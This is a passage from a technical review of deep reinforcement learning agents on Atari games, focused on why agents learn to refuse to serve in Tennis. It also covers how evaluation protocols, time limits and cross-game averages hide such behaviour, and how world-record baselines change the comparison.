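For the episodic part, the agent stores a short description of every screen in a memory that starts empty in each episode. It then looks up the ten stored descriptions most similar to the current one. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, give the formula as

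r_episodic = 1 / (√(ΣK) + c)

The similarity K is 1 for an identical screen and close to 0 for a clearly different one, and c is a small constant. Ignoring c, a screen with one match earlier in the episode earns about 1, and a screen with ten matches earns about 0.32.

The factor α measures novelty over the agent's whole training. It is computed from two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent visits. The second network predicts poorly on screens it has rarely seen, so a large error indicates novelty. The limits in the formula keep α between 1 and 5, so lifetime novelty can increase the episodic reward up to fivefold but never reduce it.

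The agent does not add this bonus to the game's reward in one fixed proportion. It learns 32 policies, each of which maximises

game reward + β · intrinsic reward

with its own weight β, from 0 to 0.3, and its own discount factor. Policies with a high β have a lower discount factor, because intrinsic rewards arrive at almost every step and need no long view. One network estimates the values for all 32, with the number of the policy as an extra input. Each player picks one of the policies at random at the start of an episode.

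In Tennis, the bonus can make serving worthwhile even for a policy that loses every rally, as long as the rallies bring less familiar screens. If α stays at its minimum, the policy with β = 0.3 earns about 0.09 per step by waiting in front of the same screen and about 0.3 per step on a sequence of screens with only one earlier match each. The difference adds up to a whole point in about five steps.

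The exploratory policy gains little by winning, however, and it may find novelty without serving. The descriptions in the episodic memory come from a network trained to predict which action the agent just took. They should therefore mainly capture things the agent controls, such as its player's position, and the ball's flight may matter much less. Walking around the court could then earn almost as much novelty reward as a rally. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues observed something like this in Ice Hockey, where the exploratory policy moved around the rink without trying to score.

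### Agent57's changes to Never Give Up

Agent57 keeps the intrinsic reward but changes how the agent learns from it. It estimates the two kinds of reward with separate networks, which have the same design but different weights:

Q = Q_game + β · Q_intrinsic

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed the reason for this in a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that seeks only this reward should go straight to the coin, while a curious one should avoid it and visit the other squares. As the researchers increased the weight of the intrinsic reward, the single network of Never Give Up had more trouble learning the route to the coin. Separate networks were far less sensitive to the weight.

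Surround, a game against a computer-controlled snake, shows the same effect. Never Give Up scored −9.32, close to random play. Using separate networks, with no other change, raised its score to 9.77, close to the maximum of 10. The researchers suggest that the curious policy gave points away because each restart led to more varied screens. Tennis also restarts after each point, so separate networks may matter there too, but the team did not include Tennis in the ten games on which it tested Agent57's components one at a time.

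The second change concerns the choice of policy. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. Before half of the episodes, on average, a player picks one of the 32 policies at random. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the highest value of

average recent game score + 1/√N

where N is the number of times the player has recently used that policy. The second term favours policies that it has tried less. Only the game's own score counts here, without discounting and without the intrinsic reward.

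The bandit could even reinforce the no-serve policy. Early in training, a policy that never serves scores 0 and one that plays may score −20, and the bonus of at most 1 for a rarely used policy cannot make up the difference. The bandit does not lock in completely, because it makes half of its choices at random, which gives each policy at least one episode in 64 on average.

Agent57's policies use discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 15 decisions a second, a reward loses about two thirds of its value after seven seconds with the lowest factor and after eleven minutes with the highest. Agent57 also trains on sequences of 160 steps, or nearly 11 seconds of play, twice as long as in the published R2D2. A longer sequence can hold more of a rally, although the researchers saw the clearest benefit in the space game Solaris.

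Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames, or about two years and eight months of continuous play, to outscore the human tester in 51 games. Skiing was the last game in which it did so, after 78 billion frames.

### The kind of exploration that Tennis needs

The Tennis scores of these related agents allow a rough comparison of their parts.

| Agent | Retrace | Intrinsic reward | Bandit | Tennis score | Spread | Runs |
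|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | No | No | 7.93 | 11.36 | 3 |
| R2D2 with Retrace | Yes | No | No | 24.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| R2D2 with Retrace and bandit | Yes | No | Discount factor only | 24.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | Yes | No | 11.06 | 6.10 | 3 |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes, in a separate network | Yes | 23.84 | 0.10 | 6 |

In Tennis, agents without any intrinsic reward get the best scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up, which uses intrinsic reward, averaged 19,094 points, while R2D2 with Retrace, which doesn't, averaged 2,300. Random actions almost never reach a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Tennis they can produce the rallies an agent needs if enough players keep acting randomly.

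If the spread around Never Give Up's average is again a standard deviation, all three of its runs scored between about 2 and 20, so each won more points than it lost. Two of R2D2's runs probably never learned to play. The intrinsic reward may have helped Never Give Up start playing but then kept it from playing as well as possible. The agent spent much of its playing time on exploratory policies, and one network had to learn both to explore and to score. In Ice Hockey, R2D2 with Retrace won by 87 goals and Never Give Up lost by 3, which fits this explanation.

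Agent57's better score does not show which of its changes helped. R2D2 with Retrace already had the maximum score, so the bandit could not raise it.

The 2025 comparison of DDQL with Double DQN also suggests that Tennis does not require curiosity. The better agent explored in the same way as the weaker one but learned from its experience differently, as in the comparison of R2D2 with and without Retrace.

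### MEME and the reduction in training

MEME, the 2022 successor to Agent57, beat the human tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, 1/200 of the frames Agent57 needed. Kapturowski and colleagues calculate that MEME passed the tester an average of 63 times faster than Agent57 across the games, from 9 times faster in Road Runner to 721 times faster in Skiing.

| Agent | Frames | Tennis score |
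|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 1 billion | −18.34 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 23.40 |
| MEME | 200 million | 23.18 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 22.79 |
| MEME with sticky actions | 200 million | 22.65 |
| MEME with sticky actions | 1 billion | 22.61 |

Agent57 was still losing nearly every point after 1 billion frames, five times as many as DQN played. MEME was winning nearly every point after 200 million frames, the same number as DQN.

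MEME reuses its experience more than Agent57 or R2D2, drawing each stored sequence six times on average. But this explains only part of the difference. The reported speeds imply that MEME had made about 59,000 training updates by 200 million frames, while Agent57 had made between 19,000 and 75,000 by a billion, depending on whether a reported "step" means one decision or one frame. If the higher figure is right, MEME learned to win with fewer updates, so it must have learned more from each update.

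Several changes could have this effect in Tennis:

- **Training all policies together.** Agent57 trains only the policy that played the episode. MEME trains all of its 16 policies on every sequence, with half of the weight on the one that played. A rally by a curious policy can then directly improve the value estimates of the policy that seeks only points, which did not have to serve to get that experience.
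- **Tolerance for nearly equal actions.** Retrace discards what follows an action that the learned policy would not have chosen. MEME continues if the action's estimated value is within about 1 per cent of the best. If the button has no effect during a rally, each movement in Tennis exists twice, with and without the button, and a strict rule would discard experience merely because the player chose the twin.
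- **Faster updating.** DQN and Agent57 compute their targets with an older copy of the network. MEME uses the current one, so a change in one estimate can affect earlier estimates sooner. For stability, it skips an update if the current estimate has already moved far from the old copy's and the update would move it further.
- **Scaling of errors.** MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size. Otherwise, policies with large values could dominate the training of those with small ones.
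- **A smoothed policy.** The best action according to the estimates can change with almost every update. MEME trains a separate output to imitate these choices, which averages out the changes. Kapturowski and colleagues write that this made the agent less likely to get stuck in a poor solution in some games, though they do not name the games.

The team removed each of these components in turn and compared the results on eight games, including Tennis, with three runs per test. Going back to the older copy of the network and dropping the safeguard hurt performance the most overall. The team does not single out Tennis when discussing these tests, so the components' order of importance may differ in that game.

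The same eight games were also used to choose MEME's settings, so its Tennis score is a weaker test of generality than a score on an unseen game would be. However, its results with sticky actions show that the agent had not simply memorised a sequence of moves.

### A head start from Pong

A person who has played one ball game can use what they learned in the next. Carr and colleagues tried to give an agent the same advantage by transferring what a network had learned in Pong to Tennis. The screens look different and the actions do not correspond, so the Pong network cannot be used in Tennis unchanged.

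One study first trained an agent on Pong and recorded 100,000 outputs of its last hidden layer, which summarise the situation in the game. It also collected 100,000 screens from random play in Tennis. A new network then learned to summarise the Tennis screens so that a second network could reconstruct each screen from its summary and a third could not distinguish the summary from one produced in Pong. The idea is that related games need similar information, such as where the ball is and how it is moving. The new network became the starting point for ordinary training in Tennis, while the layers that choose actions and estimate values started from random weights.

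Over five trials, agents that started from Pong needed fewer games than agents with a random start, though both trained for 80 million steps. Starting from Breakout slowed learning at first and then led to a large jump. The difference in playing time may be smaller than the difference in games, because a match lasts longer when the agent returns more balls.

Transfer of this kind could shorten the period when the agent loses nearly every rally. But it leaves the rewards unchanged, so an agent whose network detects the ball accurately can still learn to avoid serving. In another test, Carr and colleagues also copied the layers for actions and values from an agent already trained on Tennis, and learning became much faster. This shows that a good initial policy helps, but the method requires an agent that has already solved the problem.

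### Control built from the manual

Huang and Barbu gave their agent much more help. They read the game's manual and built its advice into a two-level controller. The upper level makes one decision per stroke, and the lower level carries it out.

When the ball is coming towards the agent, the upper level chooses where to hit it. It picks one of five distances from the net and one of seven contact points on the racket, which gives 35 possible strokes. The lower level calculates where the ball will be and moves the player there. It needs no learning, because the ball's path over the court is a straight line and the player moves a fixed distance per step. After the stroke, the player goes to the middle of the court, two thirds of the way to the net, as the manual advises after a serve.

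The agent passed the tester's score after about 100,000 frames, or less than half an hour of play. The tester had practised for two hours. The agent reached the maximum score of 24 after about 4 million frames, or 18 hours of play.

A beginner that picks joystick movements at random hardly ever returns a ball, but one that picks at random among these 35 strokes should return most of them. In the simple rally model used earlier, an agent that returns 99 per cent of balls wins 45 per cent of its points, close to the level at which serving is worthwhile. The controller can therefore start learning from its first matches which strokes win. The upper level, as Huang and Barbu describe it, also has no option to refuse to play.

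They also trained an agent without the two levels, and it learned about ten times more slowly, which is evidence that the manual's structure helped. Their comparison with deep networks that needed 200 million frames is weaker evidence, because their agent received the positions of the players and the ball as numbers and did not have to find them on the screen, and its designers had already solved movement and prediction for it. The result is good evidence about where the difficulty of Tennis lies, but the agent did not learn the game from pixels as DQN did.

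### Human positions and recordings

Starting the agent in the middle of a rally also gets it past the serve. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a person's game and began each training episode from one of them, chosen at random. Some of these positions are close enough to a reward that random actions can reach it. Hosu and Rebedea also ended each episode after 30 seconds to keep idle play from filling the replay memory.

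The method was tested on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it did much better than earlier learning methods, but it was not tested on Tennis. It might work there because an agent that starts with the ball in play could practise strokes without having to serve. As the agent improved, its value estimates for positions in a rally would rise. An occasional accidental serve would then lead to a position with a higher estimate, and the update rule would pass this value back to the serve. If the agent refused to serve, the time limit would return it to a rally within half a minute.

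Recordings of human play could help in a similar way. Hosu and Rebedea proposed storing a person's actions and rewards in a second replay memory and training on a mixture of human and agent experience. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* describes R2D3, an agent that extends R2D2 with demonstrations for tasks with sparse rewards.

The recordings could come from a player who loses. A player at the tester's level loses 24 points but wins about 16, which is about 80 times as many as a random player wins.

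### Penalties for stalling

The remaining approach changes the task. *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) extended the ALE to games between two or more agents. In Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers, one player can hold up play forever by doing nothing, so a player who stalled for several hundred frames lost the game and received the negative reward for it. The current version of Tennis has a milder penalty of one point for every three seconds of delay.

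Under the current rule, with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth −1.75. A player who serves immediately and loses each point after 50 decisions gets −1.53, so serving is slightly better even for a player who never wins.

The two-player game also removes much of the agent's original reason to refuse to serve, even without the penalty. Black and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, in which the same network controls both sides. Two equally weak players each win about half of the points, so a serve is worth about 0 from the start, compared with −0.98 for a random player against the built-in opponent. The opponent then improves at the same pace as the agent.

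However, their Tennis agent learned little more than to move quickly to the best place for receiving a simple serve and stay there. The researchers evaluated it against a random player, against whom one good return probably wins most points. Penalizing the agent for refusing to play gets it to play, but does not teach it to cover the court.

Scores from this version also cannot go on the human-normalised scale. The tester played the built-in opponent without a penalty, whereas a two-player score depends on the opponent. A penalty would change the scores even in the single-player game, because an agent that never serves would lose heavily instead of scoring 0. Researchers could apply the penalty only during training and then test the agent under the usual rules. Its score would then be comparable with the tester's, and an agent that had learned to win most of its points would gain nothing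 if it stopped serving.

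## How test conditions and averages change the result

DQN lost at Tennis by 2.5 points in 2015 and by 23.9 points in 2017, when Machado and colleagues retrained it and scored it under different conditions. On the human-normalised scale, the first result is well above 100 per cent and the second is just below 0. Training may account for some of the difference, because the 2017 agent used a lower epsilon of 0.01, as did the adjusted Double DQN that lost by 22.8 points. But the 2017 team also changed how the test games varied, what information the agent was given about the game and which of its scores counted. Such choices can raise or lower the same algorithm's score, and the choice of average affects the overall result for 57 games.

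### Idle starts, human starts and sticky actions

In the original ALE, a game always started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random change. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

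No-op starts, which Mnih and colleagues used for DQN, are a weak defence against memorisation. With up to 30 idle steps, a game has at most 31 openings, and a program can memorise a sequence of actions for each. The idle steps have no effect in Freeway, and they probably matter little in Tennis because the ball stays out of play until someone serves.

Human starts, which Nair and colleagues introduced, put the agent in far more varied situations. However, someone has to choose the starting positions, and scores from different positions are not comparable. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win by 21 points. In both methods, the game is also fully predictable once the agent takes over.

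Machado and colleagues therefore recommended sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the game. On each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This delays a change of action by a third of a frame on average, or about 6 milliseconds. If the agent holds each action for four frames, only about one change in 256 fails to take effect in that time. These delays are enough to spoil a memorised sequence but barely affect an agent that reacts to the screen. The scores below are from agents that trained for 50 million frames.

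| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other kinds of randomness can interfere with the agent more than sticky actions do. If the emulator sometimes replaces the agent's choice with a random action, a good player of Q*bert may jump off the edge of the pyramid even when it chose a safe move. A fixed random delay has a similar effect, because the agent cannot cancel an action that is still waiting. With sticky actions, the agent can choose a different action on the next step.

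Researchers also disagree about whether training needs randomness. Go-Explore, which did very well in Montezuma's Revenge, trained without it. Toromanoff and colleagues used sticky actions to add randomness in both training and testing, because an agent outside a game could rarely practise in a perfectly repeatable environment.

Sticky actions do not expose a policy of never serving in Tennis, but human starts can, and probably did for the two agents with prioritised replay. The stricter protocols are therefore better at detecting memorisation, but they drop a test that is useful for Tennis.

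### Lost lives and the set of actions

In many Atari games the player has several lives. Mnih and colleagues ended a training episode whenever DQN lost one, although test episodes continued to the end of the game. At the end of an episode, DQN's training target contains only the immediate reward, so losing a life appears to end all chance of further reward. If the episode continues, the target also includes the value of playing on with the next life, so losing a life seems much less harmful.

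Ending an episode when the agent loses a life can teach it to stay alive, but Machado and colleagues note that it can also hurt performance. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the number of lives is game-specific information. Their approach makes some games harder to learn. In Breakout, for example, the agent must press the fire button again after losing a life, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents can get stuck at this point for a long time, filling the replay memory with useless records.

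Many researchers gave their agents only the actions that have an effect in the game being played. Both later protocols offer all 18 actions in every game, so the agent must learn which ones matter. Offering all 18 also avoids relying on the reduced set, which differs between software versions for some games. This difference made it difficult to reproduce a published result in Breakout.

Neither choice affects Tennis, which has no lives and uses all 18 actions.

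### The best version or the latest one

An agent's play can get worse during training, so its published score can depend on whether researchers report its best version or its latest one. Machado and colleagues report that in Centipede, a method called Sarsa, using hand-designed descriptions of the screen, averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but only 1,189 after 200 million.

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN regularly during training and reported the best version. This method hides any later collapse and favours lucky results. Suppose a Tennis agent is exactly as good as its opponent throughout training, and a researcher tests 200 versions of it over 30 matches each. If the margin of a single match typically varies by 8 points, the average over 30 matches varies by about 1.5. The highest of the 200 averages will be around 4 points, so the agent will appear better than its opponent.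 The researcher can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again, as Wang and colleagues did for the duelling network.

Choosing the best version of an agent can also favour passive play. If some versions serve but play badly and others don't serve, a version that doesn't serve scores 0, which is higher than the negative score of any version that loses.

Machado and colleagues propose averaging the last 100 training episodes instead, after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. The agent then has to play well while it is still learning. Their DQN averaged between −23.8 and −23.9 in Tennis at all four points, and its five runs barely differed. It had not even learned the simple trick of refusing to serve. Sarsa averaged −0.1, or 153 per cent of the tester's level. Machado and colleagues say that both methods failed to make much progress in Tennis, which describes the results better than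 the percentages do.

In 2020, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues returned to reporting a maximum. For the agents they ran themselves, they averaged scores over 50 episodes and several runs, then took the highest average reached during training. Averaging over runs reduces the effect of luck on this maximum but does not remove it.

### SABER and the re-test of Rainbow

Toromanoff and colleagues combined the 2017 recommendations with a new rule for the length of a game and called the result SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms). The table compares SABER with three other protocols.

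| Setting | DQN, 2015 | Machado and colleagues, 2017 | SABER, 2019 | Agent57, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | No-op starts | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | No-op starts |
| Lost life ends a training episode | Yes | No | No | No |
| Actions | Those the game uses | All 18 | All 18 | All 18 |
| Published score | Best version | Last 100 training episodes | 100 consecutive training episodes | Highest average during training |
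| Time limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without reward | 30 minutes |

Rainbow was retrained with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives to test how much the 2017 recommendations matter. The time limit stayed at the original 30 minutes, and training at 200 million frames. On a scale where 100 per cent is the human world record, Rainbow's median fell from 4.20 to 2.61 per cent and its mean from 24.10 to 17.09 per cent. It beat the record in one game instead of two.

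The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8 points that separate Rainbow from DQN when both train under the same conditions. Comparing an old agent under lenient settings with a new one under strict settings could therefore hide most of the progress from DQN to Rainbow.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Toromanoff and colleagues ran most games only once, but they repeated 14 of them five times, and the median over those games varied by only about 0.2 percentage points. The re-test does not show which setting was responsible, because several changed at once. The team also used its own version of Rainbow, which prioritised new experience slightly differently from the original.

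### Time limits

A time limit matters most for agents that never lose. In Atlantis, a good agent can defend its city indefinitely, so its score mainly measures how long the researcher lets it play. Toromanoff and colleagues scored the same trained Rainbow agents under three limits:

| Game | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20.35 | 20.35 | 20.35 |
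| Enduro | 370 | 2,333 | 6,044 |
| Video Pinball | 96,345 | 656,572 | 2,197,678 |
| Atlantis | 129,392 | 858,765 | Still playing after 100 hours |

The human tester's episodes in 2015 lasted at most 5 minutes, so an agent with a 30-minute limit has up to six times as long to collect points. With the usual reference scores, the Atlantis result is 720 per cent of the tester's level after 5 minutes and 5,229 per cent after 30.

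A time limit also makes strong agents look alike. Several reach the 30-minute mark in Atlantis and Video Pinball with almost the same score, and the small differences are little help in comparing the algorithms. Mistakes about the limit can also go unnoticed. Toromanoff and colleagues consider a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong because no agent could collect that many points in 30 minutes.

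SABER's designers argue against a fixed limit on episode length, partly because people needed several hours to set many of the world records. But without a limit, some games never end. In Battle Zone, an emulator fault can freeze the game so that even 20 hours of random actions neither earn a reward nor end the episode. SABER therefore stops an episode after five minutes without any reward. It also has a 100-hour limit, but only for practical reasons.

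Long games also expose faults in the scoring. When an agent reaches a million points in Asterix, the counter returns to zero and the emulator reports a reward of about minus one million. An agent that passes a million points can therefore have a lower published score than a weaker agent that doesn't.

None of the three rules makes a Tennis agent serve. If the agent never serves, a fixed limit ends the match with a score of 0 after 5 or 30 minutes, and SABER ends it with the same score after 5 minutes without a point, so the choice of rule affects only how long each match lasts. In 200 million frames, such an agent can play about 11,000 five-minute matches or 1,850 thirty-minute matches.

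Accidental serves can slightly change the score. Rainbow-IQN averaged −0.04 with the five-minute limit and −0.07 under SABER's rule after 100 million frames. A lost point probably restarted SABER's five-minute clock, giving the agent more time to serve by accident and lose again.

### Five ways to average 57 games

The mean human-normalised score has no upper limit, so a few games can dominate it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report a score of 27,469 per cent for MuZero in Beam Rider, which adds 482 percentage points to the agent's mean over 57 games. Agent57's score in James Bond, nearly 50,000 per cent, adds 870 points to its mean.

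The James Bond score also shows how a mean can depend on the time limit. A related agent, R2D2 with Retrace and a bandit, learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting points. It scored around 140,000, while a version without the bandit finished the game with about 30,000. Agent57 scored 135,785, so it may well have used the same tactic.

The median is the score of the middle game, the 29th of 57 when ranked by score. Extreme scores do not affect it, but it also does not reflect how badly an agent does in the lower half. An agent could score 0 in the 28 lowest-scoring games without changing its median.

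The capped mean averages an agent's scores after limiting each to between 0 (random play) and 100 (the tester's level), so an agent can reach 100 only by at least matching the tester in every game. Counting the games in which an agent beats the tester is simpler, but it treats a score of 99 per cent the same as 0. The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. Never Give Up has a higher capped mean than R2D2 (95.1 against 94.3), but it beats the tester in 51 games and R2D2 does so in 52.

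Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended a fifth measure, the interquartile mean, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). This measure pools the scores of all runs in all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and uses more of the results than the median.

They also recommended confidence intervals, because most researchers can do only a few runs per game. To calculate one, a computer draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of these averages. If the range is wide, a few more runs could change the ranking of two agents.

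### MuZero and Agent57

The winner of the 2020 comparison between MuZero and Agent57 depends on which average is used. The interquartile means in the table are calculated from the published score for each game because scores for individual runs are not available. The other figures come from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues.

| Measure | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
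| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Interquartile mean | 2,971% | 2,139% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the tester's level | 51 | 57 |

MuZero leads on the first three measures because it usually scores higher in games that both agents play well. Agent57 leads on the other two because it doesn't fail completely in any game. MuZero's capped mean is 89.9 per cent. It gets 100 per cent in 51 games, 22 per cent in Private Eye, 3 per cent in Pitfall! and almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Skiing and Solaris, for a total of about 5,125, which is then divided by 57.

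The interquartile mean leaves out all six games in which MuZero fell short of the tester, because it drops the 14 lowest scores. Which agent is better therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. The capped mean suits a test of generality, while the other averages better reflect how high an agent scores once it has learned a game.

### Why the averages do not reveal a zero in Tennis

Capping reduces MuZero's 154 per cent in Tennis to 100, so the game is not one of its six failures. The other measures are no more informative about Tennis. The table shows how MuZero's averages would change if only its Tennis score changed.

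| Tennis score | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Capped mean | Games above the tester's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −23.8, random play | 5,659% | 2,382% | 2,971% | 88.2% | 50 |
| 0.00, the actual score | 5,662% | 2,382% | 2,971% | 89.9% | 51 |
| 24, a perfect match | 5,665% | 2,382% | 2,972% | 89.9% | 51 |

Only the capped mean and the number of games change visibly, and they do so when the result improves from random play to a draw, which an agent can achieve by standing still. Improving from a draw to a perfect match changes neither, and both would keep their actual values even if the agent lost by eight points.

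Averages across games have already hidden an improvement in Tennis. The original R2D2 averaged 7.93 in Tennis, while the version with Retrace won every point. Yet the Retrace version has a lower mean across games (3,518 against 4,622 per cent), a lower median and a slightly lower capped mean. Its gain in Tennis added less than two percentage points to the mean, and losses in other games far outweighed it.

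Toromanoff and colleagues leave Tennis and Double Dunk out of their world-record averages because neither game has a registered record. In Double Dunk, as in Tennis, their Rainbow agent scored exactly 0 under all three time limits, and it may not have started play there either. On the usual scale, a score of 0 in Double Dunk would count as 845 per cent and add about 15 percentage points to a mean over 57 games.

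### Reporting that would reveal it

Raw scores for each game are a good start, since an average of exactly 0.00 in Tennis should make a reader suspicious. But quite different agents can produce it:

| Behaviour | Rallies started per match | Points won and lost | End of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never serves | 0 | None | Time limit |
| Serves once and returns every ball, as does the opponent | 1 | None | Time limit |
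| Plays as well as the opponent | About 68 | About 34 each | One side wins the set |
| Wins half its matches 24–0 and loses the others 0–24 | 24 | 24 to 0 or 0 to 24 | One side wins the set |

Researchers could distinguish most of these cases without new experiments. The emulator already sends a separate reward for every point, so they could publish the number of points won and lost instead of only the difference. They could also report how many matches ended early. Under SABER's rule, an agent that never serves would reach the five-minute stop in every match, but the protocol requires only average scores and a histogram of the agent's results across games. Researchers could then use a short recording to tell whether an agent never serves or is stuck in an endless rally.

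Scores for individual runs would also help, because a confidence interval alone can mislead. If ten agents never serve, they all get the same score, so the interval has zero width and the agents appear perfectly reliable.

### Settings in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different protocols. In 2025, Nagarajan and colleagues mostly followed the 2017 recommendations. They used sticky actions, all 18 actions and five runs of 200 million frames, but averaged the last three evaluations instead of the last 100 training episodes.

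*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) has twice as many runs but a twentieth as much training. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) has one run per game.

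## Other ways to compare agents with people

Even with stricter test settings and better averages, the standard for human play is still one tester with two hours of practice. Some researchers have replaced the tester with world-record holders. Others compare how much practice agents and people need, change a game after training, or score agents on the aims stated in the game's manual. Tennis is a useful check on all of these measures, because a good one should rank an agent that never serves far below one that wins.

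### World records

Toromanoff and colleagues took record scores for 58 of their 61 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game records. They kept the usual formula but replaced the tester's score with the record.

The record scores are far higher than the tester's. On the usual scale, where the tester is at 100 per cent, the records have a median of 4,400 per cent and a mean of 99,300 per cent. Rainbow's median of about 200 per cent is twice the tester's level but a small fraction of the median record. The gap is especially wide in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,753 points and the record is 1,219,200. Agent57 scored 9,352 points in that game, which is 197 per cent of the tester's score but less than 1 per cent of the record.

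Toromanoff and colleagues sorted agents' results into five classes by how far they got towards the record: failing (below 1 per cent of the way), poor (below 10), medium (below 50), fair (below 100) and superhuman. Most results for Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN were failing or poor. Rainbow-IQN, the better of the two, had a median of 3.1 per cent after 200 million frames and beat the record in four games.

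The agent beat those four records only when test games could run long. It beat one record with a 30-minute limit and none with a five-minute limit. People had taken several hours to set many of the records.

One objection to this baseline is that record holders are exceptional people, often with years of practice at a single game. An agent can play far better than almost everyone and still score 10 per cent on the record scale. The scale measures how close an agent is to the best human play and has no point that marks the level of an ordinary competent player.

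A record is also the best of many attempts, while an agent's published score is usually an average. A person who plays Tennis exactly as well as the built-in opponent would average 0, but their best set out of 100 would probably be a 6–0 or 6–1 win by around 15 points. An equally skilled agent would look much weaker if a researcher compared its average with that set.

### A listed record for Tennis

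Neither Tennis nor Double Dunk had a registered record in 2019. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) nevertheless lists records for all 57 games, with 21 for both Tennis and Double Dunk. This number may be a placeholder rather than anyone's best result, because 21 is the maximum score in Pong, while a Tennis player can reach 24.

Even with a doubtful record, the scale is a more sensible measure for Tennis than the tester's score. The table uses Fan's records and the random and tester scores from the earlier comparisons.

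| Game | Listed record | The tester's level | A draw with the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 100 | 12% | 0% |
| Pong | 21 | 85% | 50% |
| Surround | 9.6 | 84% | 51% |
| Ice Hockey | 36 | 26% | 24% |
| Tennis | 21 | 35% | 53% |
| Fishing Derby | 71 | 33% | 56% |
| Double Dunk | 21 | 6% | 47% |

When scores are measured against the human world record, MuZero's score of 0 in Tennis becomes 53 per cent, and an agent that loses can no longer score above that. A perfect match is worth 107 per cent, so capping scores at 100 would still leave a large difference between a perfect match and MuZero's result. In Double Dunk, a draw falls from 845 per cent to 47.

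Replacing the tester with a stronger player corrects the top of the scale but leaves random play at the bottom. In Tennis, random play scores much worse than doing nothing, so a player who never serves still appears to be more than halfway to the record.

The rules of Tennis limit the score to 24, so researchers can use that as the upper reference instead of a record holder's score. On this scale, the tester scores 32 per cent and a draw scores 50 per cent. Pong and Boxing also have a known maximum, but most Atari games do not.

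### Counts of broken records

The number of records beaten has risen quickly since 2019. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports 22 records beaten by GDI-H3, an agent that mixes two learned policies and uses a bandit algorithm to adjust how randomly it acts. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports 24 for LBC, which forms each of its behaviors by combining several learned policies. The other figures in the table come from Fan and Xiao.

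| Agent | Training frames | Continuous play | Records counted as beaten | Median distance covered from random play to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 200 million | 38 days | 4 | 5% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 38 days | 5 | 25% |
| GDI-H3 | 200 million | 38 days | 22 | 51% |
| LBC | 1 billion | 193 days | 24 | – |
| R2D2 | 10 billion | 5 years | 15 | 34% |
| Never Give Up | 35 billion | 18 years | 8 | 21% |
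| Agent57 | 100 billion | 53 years | 18 | 44% |

In a typical game, the best agents had thus gone from getting a few per cent of the way to the record to getting about halfway there. More training did not guarantee more records. Never Give Up had three and a half times as much practice as R2D2 but beat about half as many records.

The counts of beaten records are inexact. Toromanoff and colleagues found two in Rainbow's original scores, while Fan and Xiao count four, so their lists of records probably differ. Fan's definition also counts ties as beaten records, so GDI-H3's 22 include Boxing, Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command, where it only equals the listed record. They also include Tennis and Double Dunk, where the listed record of 21 points may not be one that anyone set. Without these six games, 16 remain, including Seaquest, where GDI-H3 scored 1,000,000 points, one more than the record.

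A record of 999,999, as in Seaquest and Chopper Command, is probably where the game's counter runs out rather than the limit of the player's ability. Beating it by one point is weak evidence of better play.

Fan lists a time limit of 30 minutes for GDI-H3 and all the other agents, but some of GDI-H3's scores seem too high for that limit. In Enduro, a car race, R2D2, Agent57, MuZero and Muesli all score between 2,362 and 2,382, which suggests that half an hour is too short to score much more. GDI-H3 scores 14,300, six times as much, and this counts as beating the record of 9,500. In Atlantis it scores 3.8 million, although Toromanoff and colleagues considered even 2.3 million impossible in 30 minutes. GDI-H3 may have found a much faster way to score, but its test games more likely ran longer than the stated limit.

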